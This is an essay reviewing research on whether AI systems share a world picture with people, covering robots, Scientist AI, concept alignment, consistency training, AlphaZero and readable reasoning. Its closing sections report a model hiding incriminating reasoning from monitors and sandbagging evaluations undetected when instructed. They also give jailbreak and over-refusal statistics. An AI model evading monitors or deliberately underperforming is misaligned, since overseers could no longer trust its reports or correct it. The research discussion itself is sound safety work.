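A robot's model of a room matches its user's in nearly every detail, so explaining the whole model would make the one difference hard to notice. *Model reconciliation* means finding where the machine's model differs from the user's and explaining only that. Early methods gave the machine a complete copy of the user's model to compare with its own, but in practice nobody can supply one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to infer the relevant part of the user's model from the user's question.

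Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people who have great difficulty moving. Its software contains a list of the kinds of object it knows, a list of the objects it has located in the room, and a list of actions with the conditions each one requires. In one case, the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". The software then runs these checks in order:

1. Is this a kind of object the robot knows? The language model matches "greenish cup" to the entry for a green mug, so the answer is yes.
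2. Is the grasp already possible? It isn't among the available actions, so the user hasn't simply overlooked it.
3. Has the robot located a green mug in the room? It hasn't, so the search stops here.

(A fourth check would have looked for an unmet condition, such as a microwave door that has to be open first.)

The robot explains that it can't find the cup, and the user replies that the cup is there. In the full design, a second check uses the robot's camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the user steers the arm to the cup, and the software adds a green mug at that position. Besch and colleagues left out the camera check when they tried this on the real robot. After the correction, the robot offered to grasp the cup, and the arm picked it up.

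The robot's explanation corrects the user's picture of the robot, and the user's reply corrects the robot's picture of the room. The software accepts the user's correction even if it contradicts what the robot has recorded, as the success condition in AGM belief revision requires. This works well when the camera has missed a cup, but it would be dangerous if the user were wrong about whether a kettle was empty.

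Besch and colleagues also ran 40 test cases three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. The explanation was correct every time when the problem was a missing object, and 79% of the time when it was an unmet condition. Suggestions for fixing the problem were right 78% of the time. A model that saw only the camera image did considerably worse on all three, so the robot's own records were useful. The language model that produced the answers also marked them, though its marks agreed closely with those of one of the researchers. The robot's intended users have not yet taken part in a study.

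Many of the mistakes came from names. The robot's list had a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes mistook this for an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on unmet conditions from 79% to 92%. This is a small example of ontology identification, and it was easy to solve because engineers had written the list and knew what every entry meant. If the robot had learned its own way of dividing up the kitchen, someone would have had to work out what the robot's entries stood for before writing the dictionary.

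### World models built for inspection

The robot's user can check its model because the disagreements are about cups and doors. For systems that might do harm on a much larger scale, some researchers want a separate world model that predicts the effects of each action before the system takes it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would combine a world model, which produces theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. Engineers could use the Scientist AI to screen an AI agent's actions. When the agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various kinds of harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was above a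 limit people had set.

Even an honest forecaster can change the outcome it predicts, for instance if voters read its prediction about an election. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also want it to justify each step of an explanation when asked, much as scientists do when their peers review their work.

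A Scientist AI would weigh rival theories by their probability, so the design weakens the consistency claim's requirement of a single model. It would be more like the repairer who works out what each possible fault would cause than someone who has already settled on one fault.

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI's theories to be mostly interpretable, as the theories of human science are. One reason for hope is that a good theory is usually much shorter than the data it explains. But the shortest theory of Conway's Game of Life doesn't mention gliders. Likewise, a Scientist AI could have an excellent theory of a vault without reliably linking the word "diamond" to whatever represents the diamond in that theory, and making that link is the same problem as building an honest reporter.

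In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, describe a family of designs with three components:

- A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states what must not happen.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world described by the model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

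Suppose the specification is that a kitchen robot's arm must never move faster than 20 centimetres a second within half a metre of a person. The world model has to predict where the arm and the people will be, but it can leave out the colour of the tiles. The verifier might then prove that the chance of breaking the rule is less than one in a million per hour. But if the model includes only people who are standing up, the proof doesn't cover a toddler under the table. The proposal therefore requires the model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution.

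In this design, the specification needs terms for people, arms and speeds, and the model has to connect its predictions to those terms. The rest of the model could in principle be unreadable. But somebody has to judge whether the model leaves out anything important, which is very hard if nobody understands it.

Worden objects that Bengio's plan would at first use neural networks for both components. But he accepts that networks can be useful if conventional software checks their output, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. He asked several online AI services to write a program that calculates the area of a circle from the points where it crosses the axes of a graph, and to explain why the program works. Most programs were right, but some were wrong, and some explanations didn't match their programs.

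If the circle crosses the horizontal axis at 1 and 3 and the vertical axis at 3, a correct program gives an area of 5π. Finding this takes some algebra, but checking it only requires confirming that a centre at (2, 2) is the same distance, √5, from all three points. A verifier could similarly check a proof about a robot, but checking the proof would not reveal that the toddler is missing from the model.

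Neither proposal came with a working system. In 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero to develop Scientist AI. ARIA, a research agency of the British government, set up a programme on guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple as its director. The arguments for a separate model are good, but the papers contain no test of whether people could find the errors in a model that covered more than a small setting, such as a kitchen.

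### What Alice thinks is locked

A machine that shares a person's picture of the world also has to identify where that picture is wrong. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. She will always go to the bakery if she thinks she can reach it, but sometimes the only way there is through a building she wrongly believes is locked.

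Suppose a machine watches her on three trips. On the first, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. On the other two, she would have to cut through the building, so she goes to the fast-food place.

A standard method called *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the preferences that make someone's behaviour most sensible. It assumes that Alice knows her way around as well as the machine does. Two of her trips look like mistakes if she prefers the bakery, but only one does if she prefers fast food, so the method infers that she prefers fast food.

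Rane and colleagues have the machine infer her preferences and her picture of the city together:

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*)

Here *R* is what she prefers, *T̃* is how she thinks she can move around the city, and ζ is the route she took. All three trips make sense only if she prefers the bakery and thinks the building is locked.

In simulated mazes based on this story, the joint method inferred the right preference, while the standard method inferred the wrong one with high confidence. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people. In the case like Alice's, 70% of them worked out the right preference, and in three easier cases at least 98% did. But the researchers gave the joint method only two possible pictures of the maze, one with the shortcuts and one without, and a person could misunderstand a real city in far more ways than that.

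They also derived a limit on how much a machine can lose by ignoring the difference between the two pictures:

loss ≤ γ × *R*max × *D* / (1 − γ)²

*R*max is the largest possible reward, *D* measures how far the person's picture differs from the truth, and γ is the weight the machine gives each step compared with the one before. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 90 times *R*max × *D*, and at 0.99 it is 9,900 times. A small misunderstanding can therefore cause a large loss for a machine that plans far ahead, though this is the worst case and the usual loss may be much smaller.

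Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, turn this into a research programme. They argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can even attempt to align their values. Since using the right words doesn't prove that a system has the right concept, they want systems to connect words with sight, touch and other senses, and to adjust their understanding in conversation as people do. Studies of how children learn what an apple is could set the standard. (Training vision models on human judgments, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, is one step in this direction.)

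The programme's stated goal is to make talking to an AI system work as well as talking to a person. This is easier to test than whether the system shares our concepts, but achieving it wouldn't guarantee that it does. By the programme's own argument, a system could carry on a conversation without meaning what we mean.

It is also doubtful that concepts have to come first. One of the paper's examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The paper suggests that an adult and this child might find it hard to agree on a fair share. But the adult can pour the juice into two identical glasses, and then both will think the shares are equal. They can agree without having the same concept of volume because their different concepts give the same answer in this situation. Similarly, Alice's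 machine needs to know what she believes about the building, but it doesn't have to share her beliefs.

### The same answer whoever asks

A system can also fail to share one picture with people because it gives each of them a different one. *Consistency training* tries to prevent this by teaching a model to answer alike when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and a second version in which the user says they like the answer 5. They compare two ways of training:

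- *Training on answers*: the model answers the plain question, and engineers then train it to give the same response to the version with the opinion.
- *Training on internal activity*: engineers train the model so that its internal activity on the version with the opinion is close to its original activity on the plain question. They compare only the part of the text that the two versions share at the end.

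The researchers first tested the second idea without any training. They copied the internal activity from the plain question into a small model while it processed the version with the opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

They also trained models against *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a role-play. The training data consisted of requests that a model had refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. These are some of the results, with separate training for sycophancy and for jailbreaks:

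| Model and test | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: avoids the user's wrong answer | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoids the user's wrong answer | 86% | 89% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers general exam questions correctly after sycophancy training | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: complies with disguised harmful requests | 68% | 3% | 52% |
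| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98% | 73% | 95% |

Training on answers nearly eliminated compliance with this set of disguised requests, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce these refusals. They chose the settings with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. Some other settings made the model refuse fewer harmless requests but improved safety less.

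The two methods also changed the models in different ways. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on answers, its internal activity on the two versions of a question moved further apart, even though its answers became more alike. So a model can learn to give everyone the same answer without processing their questions the same way, and we can't infer from matching answers that it relies on a single picture of the world.

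The training does not make the answers true. If a model gets the plain question wrong, it learns to give everyone the same wrong answer. If it complies with a plain harmful request, it learns to comply with the disguised one too, though the researchers removed such cases from their data. People also have to decide in advance which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. A user's wrong opinion about 2 + 2 has no bearing on the sum. Alice's belief that the building is locked is also false, but a system that had learned to ignore it would send her to the fast-food place.

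## Should an AI system be held to a picture people can relate to?

To send Alice to the right bakery, a machine has to consider what she believes about the building, but it could store that information in a form nobody can read. The sharing claim also requires that people be able to recognise and relate to the machine's model of the world.

One reason to hold an AI system to a picture people can relate to is that people can correct the system only if they understand what it tells them. The user of the wheelchair-mounted robot could tell it where the green mug was because the robot's list had an entry for mugs. If the robot had reported only that some of its internal numbers were too low, the user could not have corrected it.

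People also give instructions in terms of their own picture of the world. The instruction "Keep the diamond in the vault" constrains an AI system only if something in its model corresponds to the diamond. If nothing does, engineers have to refer to something like the camera footage instead, which a thief can fake.

Values raise the same difficulty because, as Rane and colleagues point out, values depend on concepts. People object to broken promises and stolen wages, but a machine whose model has no concept like that of a promise could keep one only by luck.

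These reasons matter more for some systems than for others. People don't mind that they can't read how a spam filter represents email, because its mistakes are small and they can move a message out of the spam folder. The reasons also don't apply to every part of a model. A program that predicts how proteins fold can represent molecules in any way that works, provided that people can tell it not to design a poison and can check that it hasn't.

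### Whose picture?

People don't have a single picture of the world for a machine to share. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar various things were and what features they had. (A question might be whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale.) They estimated from how the answers clustered that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. People also tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their variant.

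*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree about a concept as to agree, and that people's concepts of politicians vary more than their concepts of animals. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reports low agreement about what defines a concept, even among specialists in the subject. Concepts also differ between languages, which *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) treats as a challenge for any chatbot that serves people who speak different languages.

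Training on feedback from many people doesn't solve this either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that current methods mostly fit a model to average preferences, which obscures legitimate differences between groups. If half the guests want dinner at six and half at eight, serving it at seven may suit nobody. *One fish, two fish* finds that this kind of training reduces the diversity of concepts in language models, so a chatbot's picture of the world may be narrower than the range of pictures its users hold.

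The best reply is that people cooperate even though their concepts differ. Two zoo visitors who disagree about what a penguin most resembles can still both count seven penguins. *Avoiding Conflict* is about speakers who coordinate without agreeing on concepts, and it warns that people who give matching answers may still have different concepts. So these differences are an objection to requiring AI systems to have the same concepts as people, but not to requiring only that their concepts overlap.

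People sometimes don't notice where that overlap ends. Suppose two parents ask whether a playground is safe. One uses "safe" to mean that children rarely get badly hurt there, and the other uses it to mean that they can't. Each assumes the other means the same thing, so they may argue at length about the climbing frame. A system that told them there had been three broken arms in five years, and that they were using "safe" differently, would help them more than one that adopted either parent's meaning.

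### Agreed facts and open disagreements

The playground example suggests a modest version of the claim that AI systems should share a picture of the world with people. The shared picture would contain facts anyone could check, such as the number of broken arms, and would mark the rest as disputed.

This would deal with many disagreements, but not all. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) observes that reasonable people often disagree about which facts matter and how. A system therefore influences such a dispute by choosing which facts to show people, even if every fact is correct.

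In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) builds a theory on this point. He holds that people who watch the same events don't automatically try to work out the same things from them. In one public controversy, some people see a safety risk and others see a civil-rights issue or an economic opportunity. He draws on a standard formula for choosing what to remember, the *information bottleneck*, which looks for the summary *T* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

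*I*(*X*; *T*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*)

Here *X* is everything observed, *Y* is what somebody wants to predict, and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term penalises long summaries, the second rewards useful ones, and β sets the balance between the two. The best summary depends on *Y*, so no summary is best for every purpose.

Suppose a city has a year of footage from its street cameras. A road engineer records the number and speed of the cars. A civil-rights lawyer records whom the cameras filmed and who has watched the footage. Both summaries are accurate, but neither person could reconstruct the other's from their own. The engineer may discover that a junction is dangerous, and the lawyer may discover that the police are following one man around town. If the city made them both use the same short summary, the city would probably miss one of these problems.

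Takahashi therefore describes the alignment of world models as "processability, not agreement". AI systems would translate between people's summaries and make clear what each translation leaves out. He compares this with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for their own reasons. Takahashi thinks people only need to share the ability to use one another's pictures, but he denies that this makes all conclusions equally valid.

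But the formula assumes that memory is scarce. A machine with room for all the footage could answer both the engineer and the lawyer from one model. So the argument is a reason against giving everyone the same summary, but not against the machine having a single model.

Takahashi offers a research programme rather than a tested design, and someone would still have to decide which disagreements to leave open. A system would be useless if it marked the number of broken arms as disputed because one parent refused to believe the hospital. One reasonable test is whether both sides can name an observation that would settle the matter. They probably can for the number of injuries, but not for how many injuries are too many.

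Even a good summary won't help if the system gives in to whoever is speaking. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* sets three conditions on a conversation about contested values. The system shouldn't simply mirror the user's opinion, and it should be able to keep a different view under pressure. When it does change its view, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason. A chatbot could meet these conditions and still tell the landlord and the tenant about different clauses of the lease, as long as it told both the same thing about who has to pay for the boiler.

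*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) goes further and suggests keeping measures of fairness that conflict, because the human values behind them conflict. Suppose that 60 of 100 loan applicants from one district would repay, and 40 of 100 from another, and that a bank lends to exactly those people. The bank passes one common test of fairness, because everyone who would repay gets a loan in both districts, but it fails another, which requires the same share of applicants from each district to get loans.

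The bank can hold both results in a consistent picture of the world, because the loans do pass the first test and fail the second. The conflict arises when the bank has to decide whom to lend to, and making its beliefs more consistent won't settle which test matters more.

### A queen for a knight and a bishop

A picture that people find familiar may be less accurate than an unfamiliar one. One example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts still had strong counterparts in its internal activity. So the familiar concepts were useful, but AlphaZero also plays moves that conflict with what people teach.

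Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a position in which a grandmaster chose to move his bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to attack, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. A few moves later, it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this trade because the pushed pawn has left Black's king exposed, even though players learn to count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing.

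If engineers had made AlphaZero follow the principles in chess books, it would have missed this plan. But requiring a plan that people can follow would not have ruled this one out, because people already have words for the bishop, the pawn and the exposed king, and a few sentences are enough to explain why the sacrifice works. Under the sharing claim, people must be able to follow a machine's conclusions, but those conclusions can still surprise them.

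Other knowledge may be harder to put into familiar terms. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines the trade-offs of making a language model's parts readable. Its training method pushes units inside the network to act as clear detectors, each decisively on or off. Too much of this pressure produced units that were clear but useless, because they gave the same output for every text. Requiring the units' outputs to vary restored both readability and the quality of the model's predictions.

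At least some of the loss therefore came from a poor method of getting readability rather than from readability itself. But these networks had only 125 million parameters, and each result came from a single training run, so the loss for a large model could be quite different.

How much accuracy is worth giving up for reasoning people can follow depends on what else they can check. People don't need to follow a chess program's reasoning to see whether it won. But if a machine recommends where to build a dam that will stand for a century, people have to decide whether to trust it before they can see the result, and its reasoning may be most of what they have to judge it by.

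### Teaching grandmasters

Perhaps people can learn the machine's concepts instead. Schut and colleagues tried this with chess, looking for concepts in AlphaZero by comparing the line of play it chose with worse lines it had considered. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity along which the chosen line scored higher than the worse lines at each step.

This produced many candidate concepts, most of which were no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts could be described at least as well using patterns from human games, leaving fewer than 2% of the original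 candidates.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
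| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because only four players took part. They also admit that the first puzzles may only have taught the players to look for strange moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked for something similar by also training it on unrelated positions, which helped it much less. A similar check on the human players would have made the result more convincing.

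The experiment gives reason for optimism about what people can learn, but it also suggests that this remedy may be limited. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before the lessons began. Players who learn to choose the machine's move may also still be unable to check it. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if the player agreed with AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the examples of one concept have in common. Players who learn to imitate AlphaZero this well may also copy its mistakes.

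### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for machines' concepts. Chess players can discuss a fork or a pin because they have words for them. The researchers compare words for mach
concepts to words such as the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy sociability that English needs a whole phrase to express. People could describe a machine's concept at length each time, but a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

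A new word also discourages people from assuming too much. If researchers find something in a network that responds to cheerful and gloomy reviews, calling it "sentiment" suggests that it matches the human concept, while a new name reminds them that it may not. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim don't expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as machines improve, because a machine with abilities that people lack is likely to have concepts they lack too.

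Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of adding such words. They added a new word to the vocabulary of a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, and adjusted only the numbers representing it until asking for, say, "a *blick* answer" (*blick* is a made-up example) produced the right kind of answer. They trained seven words this way, for things like short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word produced 92% of the change in behaviour found in the training examples.

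The model could also describe its new words. To test a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word. Longer descriptions produced 83% of the change on average, but the best single-word synonym produced only 39%.

Gemma's synonyms for its learned concept of "single-sentence" included a very odd one, "lack". When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never learned the new word, but its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The two models apparently shared a meaning of "lack" that English speakers don't know.

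So far, new words have worked better for teaching machines human concepts than for helping people understand machine concepts. People had chosen all seven of these concepts beforehand. The researchers also trained a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, which is closer to a concept of the machine's own. But people can ask for such answers without knowing what the answers have in common. And "lack" shows that a machine's explanation can use only familiar words and still not mean what a reader would think.

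### When the account isn't the one the system acts on

A relatable account helps people only if the system acts on it. In the thought experiment about eliciting latent knowledge, the reporter that simulates a human viewer gives a relatable account of the vault, but that account is wrong exactly when a thief has fooled the camera. In the chess experiments, networks similarly made moves that were illegal according to their own reports of the board.

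Many current language models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it indicates what Astra can do more than what it usually does.

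A model's written reasoning is good evidence of how it reached a decision if the model can't adjust that reasoning to suit a reader. As the model gets better at adjusting its reasoning, an innocent-looking account becomes weaker evidence, however clear it is. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading the chain of thought.

A model's reasoning may also become harder to read if more of it happens before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of *looped Transformers*, a design that allows this by running the same layers of a network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the steps of a model's reasoning.

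People also explain their actions after the fact, and we usually accept their explanations without being able to check them. But we know from long experience when those explanations tend to go wrong, for instance when people are embarrassed or have money at stake. We have much less experience with machines, and what we learn about one model may not apply to the next.

A better reply is that people can test whether a system acts on its account. If it does, changing the account should change what the system does, much as swapping the pattern for France inside a Claude model changed its answers. Engineers could also build a system that can act only through a world model people can inspect.

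Training a system only to sound relatable could make matters worse, because people would reward both the honest reporter in the vault example and the one that simulates what a human viewer would believe.

### A shared picture and good aims

Rane and colleagues call shared concepts a prerequisite for shared values, which leaves room for a system that has the concepts but not the values. Such a system could know exactly what people mean by a promise and still break one whenever that was useful, just as a guard and a burglar with opposite aims can agree about every lock in a building.

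Understanding how people see the world can make a badly motivated AI system more dangerous. A con artist needs to know what his victim believes, what would make her suspicious and what would reassure her. Training a system in human concepts is supposed to make it easier for people to understand, but it may mostly improve the system's understanding of people.

The reply is that a shared model makes bad aims easier to notice. If the burglar had to submit his plan to the building's owner in terms of doors, alarms and guards, she could read it and refuse. She would have less need to read the plans of someone she had good reason to trust. So a shared model is most valuable when people are unsure what a system is aiming at, provided someone checks its plans and has the power to stop it.

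Good behaviour and readable reasoning don't always improve together. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. A developer might sensibly prefer the better-behaved model, but developers also rely on evaluations to judge a model's behaviour, and when OpenAI had Astra deliberately underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected.
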